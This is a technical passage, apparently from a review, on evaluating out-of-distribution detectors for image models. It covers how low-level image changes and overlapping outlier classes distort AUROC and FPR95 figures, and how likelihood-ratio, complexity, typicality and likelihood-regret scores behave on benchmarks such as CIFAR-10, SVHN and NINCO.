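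Brightness can matter as much. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), Choi, Yoon and colleagues multiplied the brightness of SVHN images by factors from 0.2 to 1.8 and used them to test detectors trained on CIFAR-10. One detector, a likelihood ratio that uses blurred images for its second model, scored 0.995 on the darkest images, 0.947 on the originals and 0.312 on the brightest. Their own detector's score varied much less, between 0.807 and 0.965.

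More recent studies vary many properties in turn. Bomatter and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and compression. They compared the likelihood from a flow-matching model with a new score closely related to the white noise test. To compute this score, they run the flow backwards to turn an image into 3,072 numbers, which should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian if the image is an inlier. One statistic checks their distribution, and another checks for autocorrelation. The score is whichever statistic is more extreme compared with inliers.

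| Test images, with CIFAR-10 as inliers | Likelihood | New score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 with pixelation | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 with JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered contrast | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| SVHN | 0.105 | 0.946 |
| CelebA | 0.496 | 0.671 |

The damaged images show the same animals and vehicles, yet the AUROC of the likelihood test ranges from 0.19 to 1.00. Blur alone brings it to 0.20, not far from the 0.105 for the house numbers in SVHN. Low-level changes can therefore produce almost the whole range of scores reported for different datasets, including most of the reversal on SVHN.

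The new score is much better on SVHN, but it is more sensitive to JPEG compression than to replacing animals and vehicles with human faces. Bomatter and colleagues count the sensitivity to damage as a success, and for some purposes it is. But none of their tests changed the content alone, so their 0.946 on SVHN does not show that the score would respond to an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary photograph.

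### Which differences deserve an alarm?

Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should respond only to differences in content, and that the user's task determines what counts as content. A photograph of a kitchen with a bed in it is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but not for one that identifies objects, which should recognize a bed even in an unusual place. A user who wanted the object identifier to be less certain about the bed because it is in a kitchen would in effect be asking for a biased model.

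On this view, a reliable model should tolerate changes of camera or compression. Ahmed and Courville extend the argument to density models, which researchers often present as independent of any later task. They say that without a task, nobody can decide which of the countless possible differences matter, and a good benchmark score may have little to do with performance in use. They accept that the usual dataset pairs can help diagnose odd behaviour in density models, such as the high likelihoods for house numbers, but they object to using the pairs to measure how well detection works in practice.

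Some researchers still hold this position. *COOkeD* (2025), which combines several classifiers into one detector, defines an input as an inlier whenever its class appeared in training, however much the lighting, style or quality has changed. According to the paper, the near-outlier datasets in the usual benchmarks differ from the inliers only in content, while the far-outlier datasets also differ in appearance. This explains why far outliers are easier to detect.

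Wang and colleagues built their own tests around content, but they note that low-level differences can matter too. X-ray images from different hospitals can differ at a low level, which can affect a model's diagnoses. A hospital would want to know if its scanner produces images unlike those in the training data, even if the patients have familiar diseases. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues more generally that a detector should catch low-level changes because they can make a classifier's answers unreliable.

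The two sides disagree more about what classifiers can withstand than about principle. Ahmed and Courville describe how a model should behave when the camera changes, while their critics point to models that fail. Measuring a classifier's accuracy can settle the question for a given system. An alarm for compression is false if the classifier is as accurate on compressed images as on the originals, but useful if its accuracy collapses, regardless of what the images show. An AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN doesn't measure this, because content and texture change together and the test doesn't involve a classifier.

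Some recent evaluations therefore report separate results for different kinds of change. *TASTE* (2026), a study of detectors designed around a particular task, tests them separately on new content, low-level damage, geometric distortions and images altered to fool a classifier. Performance varied substantially between these groups and between individual kinds of damage. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses measurements from a diffusion model to identify the kind of change instead of giving only one outlier score. This is useful because the right response depends on what has changed, since a noisy image may need only denoising but an unfamiliar object needs a new label.

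## What happens when the outlier classes overlap with the training classes?

The standard protocol counts every image in the second dataset as an outlier. This mislabels images that show something from a training class. Ahmed and Courville noticed that TinyImageNet, a common source of outliers for CIFAR-10, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put the overlap at about 15% of TinyImageNet's test images, including six breeds of dog. A benchmark collection, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), leaves out 1,203 TinyImageNet images for this reason. CIFAR-100 overlaps with even more of TinyImageNet. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) dropped 42 of the 200 TinyImageNet classes, including school buses and bullet trains, because CIFAR-100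 has buses and trains.

CIFAR-100 shares no class names with CIFAR-10, but its wolves and pickup trucks are so similar to CIFAR-10's dogs and trucks that a detector could reasonably accept them.

### What overlap does to the numbers

Suppose a share c of the supposed outliers are really ordinary inliers. When the AUROC compares a random outlier with a random inlier, the outlier is genuine with probability 1 − c, and it then scores higher with probability A, the detector's true AUROC. With probability c, the comparison is between two inliers, and either is equally likely to score higher. Therefore

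measured AUROC = (1 − c) · A + 0.5 · c

If a fifth of the outliers are mislabelled, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 appears to have 0.86.

The same reasoning works for FPR95, here meaning the share of outliers that the detector accepts. If F is the true rate, then

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) · F + 0.95 · c

The detector correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled images, but the evaluation counts each one as an error. If 20% of the outlier set is mislabelled (c = 0.2), a true error rate of 10% is measured as 27%. A detector that rejected every real outlier would still have a measured error rate of 19%.

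Mislabelling moves every AUROC towards 0.5, so it raises the score of a detector that does worse than chance. The flow that scored 0.063 with CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers would score 0.15 if a fifth of the images labelled as outliers were really CIFAR-10 photographs.

Under these formulas, overlap shrinks the gaps between detectors but never changes their order. That holds only if the mislabelled images score like ordinary inliers. More generally,

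measured AUROC = (1 − c) · A + c · B

where B is the probability that a mislabelled image scores higher than an inlier. B can differ between detectors. A detector that recognizes dogs might have A = 0.90 and B = 0.50, while one that responds to a quirk of the second dataset's files might have A = 0.85 and B = 0.95. With c = 0.2, the first gets 0.82 and the second 0.87, so the worse detector of new content wins.

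Yang, Wang and colleagues tested three published detectors with CIFAR-10 as inliers and TinyImageNet as outliers, although both datasets contain dogs. If 15% of the outliers had scored like ordinary inliers, no detector could have exceeded an AUROC of 0.925. All three scored at least 0.995, so they must have been rejecting TinyImageNet's dogs along with the rest of the dataset. The researchers then relabeled the overlapping images as inliers.

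| Detector | AUROC, original labels | AUROC, corrected labels | FPR95, original labels | FPR95, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.46% | 55.0% |
| Energy score | 0.995 | 0.904 | 1.56% | 50.6% |
| MCD | 0.999 | 0.889 | 0.01% | 68.6% |

A detector that separated the two datasets perfectly but ignored what the images show would do about as badly. Adding the 1,200 to 1,500 moved images to CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images gives 11,200 to 11,500 inliers, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them can reject only about 560 to 575. Even if all of those rejections were moved images, as they would be for this detector, it would still accept between 53% and 62% of the moved images. It would accept the same share of the true outliers, since it cannot distinguish one TinyImageNet image from another. The measured rates lie around that range.

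### An audit of ImageNet's outlier sets

The problem is worse for ImageNet, because its 1,000 classes cover so much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*) examined 400 random images from each popular outlier set. They counted an image as an inlier if it showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

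Outlier classes can overlap with the training classes in two ways. Sometimes the whole class overlaps, as with the hayfields in Places, a collection of scenes, because hay is an ImageNet class. In other cases, only some of the images in an outlier class contain objects from ImageNet classes. A photograph of the sky may include a plane, a table knife often lies next to a plate, and the "striped" category in Textures includes zebras.

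The table compares their counts with the FPR95 that a perfect detector would get if the overlapping images scored like ordinary inliers. The last column gives the rates that *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports for the full, uncleaned sets. Each rate is the best result from 21 detection scores used with a strong classifier, EVA02-L.

| Outlier set | Images showing an ImageNet class | FPR95 of a perfect detector, by the formula | Best measured FPR95 |
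|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% | 40.2% |
| SSB, easy | 53.4% | 51% | 30.0% |
| SSB, hard | 41.6% | 40% | 33.1% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 36% | 13.8% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 30% | 48.2% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 26% | 11.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% | 18.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% | 1.2% |

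Nine of the eleven measured rates are lower than a perfect detector's should be, so the overlapping images can't all score like ordinary inliers. Many show the familiar object small, half hidden or in an odd setting, and a detector may well reject them. The simple formula exaggerates the damage on these sets, sometimes by a lot, and the only way to measure the actual damage is to rescore the cleaned images.

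Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of cleaning using a vision transformer and two scores. One was the classifier's confidence in its top class, the usual baseline. The other was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for how the features normally vary. On Species, cleaning lowered the FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points for the baseline and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

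The better score gained more each time, partly because overlap adds c · (0.95 − F) to the measured rate, an amount that grows as the true rate F falls. With Species' overlap of 57%, true rates of 10% and 40% would be measured as 58% and 71%, shrinking a 30-point gap to 13 points.

Better models are also better at spotting training-class objects that were left in the outlier images by mistake. One such image shows a flying fox hanging in front of some oranges, which are an ImageNet class. The transformer recognizes the oranges and accepts the image as in-distribution. ResNet-50, an older network, predicts "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and so rejects the image as an outlier. The benchmark scores the transformer as wrong and ResNet-50 as right. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors were images that did contain an ImageNet object.

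### Cleaner outlier sets and their limits

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves. They interpreted ImageNet's class names broadly. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has a class called "orangutan", even though that class also lists the scientific name of the Bornean species. They kept northern elephant seals, which have no external ears and so don't belong in ImageNet's sea lion class.

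Some NINCO classes remain very hard to detect as outliers. The vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. An average over 64 classes hides this, so the researchers recommend publishing the result for each class. The ranking of detectors also changed between the old sets and NINCO. For one transformer, ViM, which combines features with the classifier's outputs, did best on the old sets, while the Mahalanobis distance did best on NINCO. This change can't be attributed entirely to cleaning, because NINCO also has different classes.

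Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, object that NINCO's images come from different sources than ImageNet's, so a detector might rely on differences in how the two sets were collected. They drew their own outliers from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains the 1,000-class version. They removed the 1,000 classes and every broader or narrower category, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because the category tree is unreliable there. For instance, it does not list cattle under "herbivore". They then spent 20 hours picking classes that people can tell apart from the inliers by eye, which ruled out violas because they look like violins, and six more hours removing mislabelled images. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

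On this set, recent detectors barely improved on the classifier's confidence. But the set contains no living things, so it cannot test whether a detector would notice an unfamiliar animal. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) add in *ICONIC-444* that many modern classifiers were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and may already have seen similar images, which would inflate their scores. This is a reasonable worry, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial advantage on the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K also contains.

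Krumpl and colleagues took their own photographs instead of using ones from the web. They dropped almonds, wheat grains, glass shards and hundreds of other kinds of object through an industrial sorting machine, one class at a time, and photographed each object once in mid-air against a blue background. Their dataset, ICONIC-444, has 3.1 million images in 444 classes. A researcher can, for example, train on 12 varieties of wheat and test on other foods, non-food objects or ordinary photographs.

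The best of 22 detectors, averaged over four such tasks and two networks, had an FPR95 of 36% on other foods and 20% on non-food objects. In the almond task, it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. It made almost no errors on ordinary photographs, but those lack the blue background, so that result is weak evidence that it recognizes content. The labels are nearly as clean as possible, but the domain is narrow, and Krumpl and colleagues found that the methods rank differently than on ImageNet.

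Rozumnyi and colleagues found outliers in ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators checked these using reverse image search and a language model's descriptions. They confirmed 655 as outliers, classified 962 as inliers and could not decide on the other 980. One of the outliers is a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

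These images went through the same collection process as the inliers, so a detector can't use their source to tell them apart. With EVA02-L and the best score for each set, the FPR95 was 65.0% on these images, against 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The experiment cannot separate two possible causes of this gap. Hidden differences between sources may have made the earlier sets easier, and these images are unusually hard, since people had already mistakenly given all 655 an ImageNet label. They also show that inlier sets contain outliers, though 655 in 50,000 is too few to matter much. By the first formula, they would lower an AUROC of 0.95 to about 0.944.

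### Outliers chosen to fool one network

Besides its 20% overlap, ImageNet-O is flawed because its makers used the mistakes of a single network to decide which outliers were hard. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes how they went through ImageNet images from outside the 1,000 classes and kept those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O, using each one's confidence as the score. All 524 others beat ResNet-50. One would expect this result if the images were selected for ResNet-50's errors, and it doesn't show whether ResNet-50 is the worst detector on other outliers. A set of images picked because one Glow model gave them high likelihoods would be unfair to Glow in the same way.

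Galil and colleagues propose choosing hard outliers separately for each model. They take 200 images from every candidate class and use 150 of them to measure the model's average confidence about that class. They rank the classes by this average, which serves as a measure of difficulty, and test the model on the other 50 images of each class at 11 levels of difficulty. This avoids singling out any one network. However, two models at the same level may face different classes, so the comparison is between each model's own hard cases.

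### Taking outliers from the same dataset

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by splitting one dataset into inlier and outlier classes, because all the images then come from the same source. They make this split in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

In the one-against-the-rest protocol, the model trains on a single class, such as CIFAR-10's deer, and the other nine classes are outliers. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) calls this protocol ubiquitous, and *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still uses it for its image tests. In the reverse protocol, the model trains on nine classes and the tenth is the outlier, with each class held out in turn. *OMASGAN* (2021), which builds a detector from a generative adversarial network, describes holding out one class as the harder test. *NeuCoReClass AD* (2025) found that time-series detectors behaved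 markedly differently under the two protocols, and considers a varied set of inliers more realistic.

One-against-the-rest looks easier partly because the average hides the hard cases. In *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows* (2022), the outliers with the lowest outlier scores came from classes similar to the training class, such as trucks for a model trained on cars. Suppose a model trained on dogs has an AUROC of 0.55 on cats and 0.95 on each of the other eight classes. Its average AUROC is 0.91, which looks good even though the model can hardly tell cats from dogs.

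*OCGAN* (2019) points out that two versions of the one-against-the-rest protocol are in use, so the name alone doesn't specify the set-up. The first trains on 80% of the inlier class and makes outliers half of the test set. The second keeps the dataset's official split and tests on all classes, which for CIFAR-10 means nine outliers for every inlier. The difference in outlier proportions matters most for average precision, where guessing scores 0.5 in the first version and 0.9 in the second.

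Ahmed and Courville, who want detectors to respond to content, recommend holding out each class in turn. They argue that people with only one inlier class usually care about subtle variations of the same object, not differences as large as that between a deer and a frog. For harder tests, they suggest groups of similar ImageNet classes, such as six kinds of spider or twelve kinds of hound.

They also advise against a single fixed split, because it may happen to favour one method. The 360OpenSet outliers, for example, are always the same 360 classes, which ImageNet's organizers dropped between 2010 and 2012. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) show in *Testing the Test* how much results can depend on which classes are held out. They held out each class of three datasets in turn and applied three standard detectors, one of which measures the distance to the nearest training images. The detectors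 worked either on pixels or on the codes of a variational autoencoder.

| Dataset | Held-out classes with AUROC below 0.5, pixels | Held-out classes with AUROC below 0.5, autoencoder codes |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43% | 50% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 43% | 50% |

Someone who held out just one CIFAR-10 class could therefore report success or complete failure with the same detector, depending on the class they chose. Repeating the test for every class reveals this variation, provided the paper includes all ten results and not only their average.

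Ascárate and colleagues doubt that even the full set of results measures a general ability to detect outliers. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, between 76% and 84% of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to other classes. With ten equally common classes, chance would give about 90%, so the classes are thoroughly mixed in these representations. High scores indicate outliers for some held-out classes and inliers for others, and reversing the score would only change which classes the detector fails on. Ahmed and Courville could reply that a frog is still not a deer, and that a detector that confuses them has failed a fair test. The test is fair for someone who needs to detect new kinds of object, but passing it with one class held out is no evidence that the detector will pass with another.

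A held-out class must also be removed from the training data, which is easy to get wrong. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents where memos were the outliers. The memos were also in the training data. After Balachandran removed them and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The first formula would give 0.5 if the memos were a random sample of the training documents, but they evidently looked more typical than the average inlier, so B was below 0.5.

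Balachandran suggests suspecting this mistake when a classifier trained with labels separates the "outliers" almost perfectly but every unsupervised detector does badly. This pattern can also appear when the classes are merely similar, as it did for one of 24 standard dataset pairs, with CIFAR-100 as inliers and CIFAR-10 as outliers.

### Which findings apply to generative models?

Nearly all of these audits tested classifiers, so the measured effects of cleaning may not apply to detectors built on generative models. The arithmetic applies to any detector, and so do the counts of overlapping images, since a picture of a hayfield contains hay regardless of which model is tested.

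Classifiers and generative models treat an image differently. If a classifier detects oranges behind a flying fox, it has detected a class it was trained on. A generative model assigns a density to the whole image, and flying foxes in front of oranges may be very rare in ImageNet even though oranges are common. For a generative detector, labelling an image as an outlier is therefore more clearly an error when its whole class overlaps with a training class than when only a background object does. Even TinyImageNet's dog images are strictly outliers if their files differ systematically from CIFAR-10's, although few users would want a detector to flag them for that.

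Classifiers can also fail for some reasons that generative models don't share. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance between its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, because the network hadn't needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats. A generative model has to model every pixel, so it can't ignore those features in the same way, but they may contribute very little to the likelihood it assigns.

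For that reason, cleaning might hardly change the AUROC of a plain likelihood test. If TinyImageNet's dogs have much the same texture and smoothness as its other pictures, their likelihoods will be similar too, and B will be close to A. An engineer could wrongly conclude from the stable AUROC that the overlap was harmless, when the detector had never responded to what the pictures show.

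## Do corrected likelihood scores work on outliers they were not designed for?

The plain likelihood test responds mostly to texture and smoothness, so researchers have proposed many corrections. Each correction assumes that outliers differ from inliers in a particular way. A correction performs best on dataset pairs that satisfy its assumption, so testing it on pairs that violate the assumption is more informative.

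### Comparing with a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an image into a background, such as the black area around a shoe, and a semantic part, such as the shoe. For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, an image's share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood. Ren and colleagues concluded that the background influenced the likelihood more than the objects did, and they tried to cancel the background's effect with a second model.

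1. Train a model p on the inliers.
2. Replace a random 10% to 30% of the pixel values in the training images with other values, and train a model p₀ of the same design on the damaged images.
3. Score each image by its likelihood ratio, log p(x) − log p₀(x), and flag it if the ratio is low.

The damage should destroy the objects but preserve the general statistics of the background. If both models then predict backgrounds equally well, the background terms cancel and only the objects affect the score. The method therefore assumes that outliers differ from inliers in their objects, and that the two models predict everything else equally well.

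Averaged over ten training runs, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It did much worse on NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces that Ren and colleagues used to choose the second model's settings. The nine settings they tried scored between 0.36 and 0.80 on the letters, and the setting that did best on the letters scored 0.996 on MNIST. The ratio may do worse on the letters because they tend to fill more of the frame than handwritten digits do, which leaves less background to cancel.

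How well the ratio works also depends on the type of model. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) applied it to variational autoencoders and got only 0.265 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They suggest that an autoencoder's short code smooths out the background and leaves too little contrast between the two models.

Another choice for the second model is the local PixelCNN described earlier, which predicts each pixel from 24 nearby ones. Zhang and Wischik count this as a likelihood ratio too, with the local model serving as the model of the outliers. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, the average ratio of the full model's likelihood to the local model's is higher for inliers than for CelebA or SVHN, as it should be. This version assumes that outliers share the inliers' local structure. If an outlier has an unfamiliar texture, both models predict it badly, and the difference between their log-likelihoods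 need not be small.

### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blame the complexity of the whole image instead of its background. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour, and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave the simpler versions progressively higher likelihoods. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Their score subtracts the file size:

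S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x)

Here d is the number of values in the image and L(x) is the size of its losslessly compressed file in bits per value. A high S indicates an outlier. A compressor that stores an image in b bits corresponds to a model that gives the image probability 2⁻ᵇ, so S is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the general model. Computing S requires no second round of training, but someone has to choose the compressor. The table gives AUROCs for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

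| Outliers | Plain likelihood | Corrected with PNG | Corrected with JPEG2000 | Corrected with FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

No compressor is best on every dataset, and the choice can change the score greatly. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, Glow scored 0.997 with FLIF as the compressor but 0.493 with JPEG2000.

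The figures are also somewhat inflated, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the inliers. When they tested unseen CIFAR-10 images as outliers, Glow with FLIF scored 0.618 instead of the ideal 0.5, which makes its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 less impressive. PixelCNN++ scored 0.514 on the unseen CIFAR-10 images and 0.535 on CIFAR-100, so its score hardly distinguished the two.

Wang and colleagues tested the correction independently in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, with the same models they used in their white noise test.

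| Inliers | Outliers | Autoregressive model | Autoencoder, 64-number code | Autoencoder, 512-number code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The score is nearly perfect when the inliers are faces, but it falls below chance on two other combinations of model and data. The entropy identity helps to explain why. Let P be the inlier distribution, Q the outlier distribution and r the distribution that corresponds to the compressor. The entropy of each dataset cancels, and outliers get the higher average score only if

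KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) > KL(Q‖r) − KL(P‖r)

In other words, the trained model's fit must worsen more than the compressor's when the inputs change from inliers to outliers. A model trained only on faces fits house numbers and animals much worse than faces, so the condition is easy to meet. A model trained on TinyImageNet has learned from a wide range of photographs, including many animals and vehicles, and probably fits CIFAR-10 nearly as well as TinyImageNet. With the autoregressive model, the plain likelihood scored 0.28 on that pair. The correction raised the score to 0.39, which is still too low.

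For CIFAR-10 against CelebA with the smaller autoencoder, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.39. The score is based on the assumption that outliers with misleadingly high likelihoods are simple. When outliers are more complex than inliers, subtracting the file size lowers their scores more than it lowers the inliers' scores. Suppose inliers average 3.0 bits per dimension under the model and 4.0 in the compressed file, while outliers average 3.2 and 4.3. The plain likelihood ranks the outliers correctly, but S averages −1.0 for inliers and −1.1 for outliers, which reverses the order.

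The faces may have been more complex in this sense. Serrà and colleagues found that CelebA images compressed slightly better than CIFAR-10 images, but the two groups prepared the faces differently, so the assumption could hold for this pair of datasets in one study but not in another.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the problem on one of their synthetic datasets with blended images as inliers. The outliers were slightly more complex than the inliers, as measured by the compressor, and the autoregressive model's corrected score was no better than chance. On their CIFAR-100 subset, which differs from CIFAR-10 mostly in content, the correction scored between 0.61 and 0.73.

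### Flagging likelihoods that are too high or too low

The two-sided likelihood test makes no attempt to repair the likelihood. It flags an image whose log-likelihood is far from the inlier average or median m in either direction:

T(x) = |log p(x) − m|

It is the single-image version of a test for the typical set, and it assumes that outliers have unusual likelihoods. The table gives the AUROCs that Wang and colleagues measured.

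| Inliers | Outliers | Autoregressive model | Autoencoder, 64-number code | Autoencoder, 512-number code | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

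The two-sided test never fails as badly as the plain likelihood does on SVHN, but it detects outliers less well than a one-sided test in the right direction. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the plain likelihood of the autoregressive model had an AUROC of 0.16, so someone who knew that house numbers get high likelihoods could reverse it and get 0.84. The two-sided test reached only 0.69 because it also gives high outlier scores to the least likely photographs. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where low likelihood was the right signal, the two-sided test lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77.

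The two-sided test assumes that an outlier's likelihood is unusually high or low, which is false for some outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CelebA faces as the outliers, Serrà and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.458 with Glow and 0.414 with PixelCNN++. Both are below 0.5, which means that the faces' likelihoods tended to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of CIFAR-10's own images. On Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 subset, the test's AUROC was at most 0.59 with any model.

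Testing several images together makes smaller differences visible. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* takes a batch of M images and computes

ε = |−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H|

where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images, an estimate of the model's entropy. To set the threshold, the researchers repeatedly drew batches from unseen inliers and chose a value that about 1% of those batches exceeded.

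Averaging log-likelihoods over M images reduces their standard deviation by a factor of √M. Suppose the log-likelihoods of single images have a standard deviation of s, and outliers average s/2 higher than inliers. That difference is hard to see in one image, but the average of 25 images has a standard deviation of s/5, so the same difference is 2.5 standard deviations. The table shows the share of outlier batches that the test flagged.

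| Model | Inliers | Outliers | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

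Larger batches don't help if the average likelihoods are the same. PixelCNN gave NotMNIST letters almost exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as clothes, so the test failed at every batch size, although it worked on the same letters with Glow. The test did even worse with a Glow trained on CelebA, because the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of unseen faces. No threshold could flag the CIFAR images without also flagging the faces.

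With CIFAR-10 as inliers and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of batches, even when each batch had 150 images. The typicality study attributes this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets share no class names, so similar textures are a more likely explanation.

The batch test also assumes that all the images in a batch come from the same source. If one of 25 images is an outlier, it shifts the batch average by a twenty-fifth of its own deviation. It would have to deviate by five standard deviations to shift the average by one standard deviation of that average.

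A comparison table in the paper by Serrà and colleagues understates the test's performance. It lists AUROCs of 0.140 on MNIST and 0.420 on SVHN, which would be worse than guessing, but those numbers match the shares of two-image batches that the test flagged when used with Glow. Flagging 42% of outlier batches at a 1% false alarm rate is far better than chance.

### Measuring the encoder's mistakes

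Xiao and colleagues designed likelihood regret for variational autoencoders. It measures how much an image's likelihood would increase if a better guess replaced q, the encoder's distribution over plausible codes for the image.

1. Compute the lower bound on the image's log-likelihood, using the encoder's guess.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder, or the guess itself, to raise the bound for this image alone.
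3. Subtract the first bound from the improved one. A large gain indicates an outlier.

The gain has a simple interpretation. The lower bound equals log p(x) − KL(q‖p(z|x)), where p(z|x) is the true distribution of codes z for the image. Since the decoder stays fixed, log p(x) is the same before and after the adjustment and cancels:

regret = KL(q_encoder‖p(z|x)) − KL(q_best‖p(z|x))

Likelihood regret measures the encoder's error on an image, and the image's likelihood cancels out. This avoids the bias towards simple images, but it assumes that encoders make larger errors on outliers. The score will miss outliers on which the encoder's error is no larger than on inliers.

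The next table compares the earlier corrections with the version that adjusts the whole encoder, using autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

| Outliers | Plain likelihood | Likelihood regret | Complexity score, PNG | Complexity score, JPEG2000 | Background ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.265 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.564 | 0.447 |
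| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.315 | 0.632 |
| Single-colour images | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.470 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 1.000 |

Xiao and colleagues describe their score, likelihood regret, as effective on every task they tried. This overstates its performance on faces and scenes, where it reaches about 0.7. They suggest that these images are hard because their texture resembles that of CIFAR-10. If so, likelihood regret is weakest when outliers differ from the training data mainly in content, but none of their tests isolates content.

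The method failed when the decoder was adjusted along with the encoder. The AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.195, because the model could then fit any single image, familiar or not. Large autoencoders that overfit their training images had a milder problem, because their encoders also made larger errors on new inliers.

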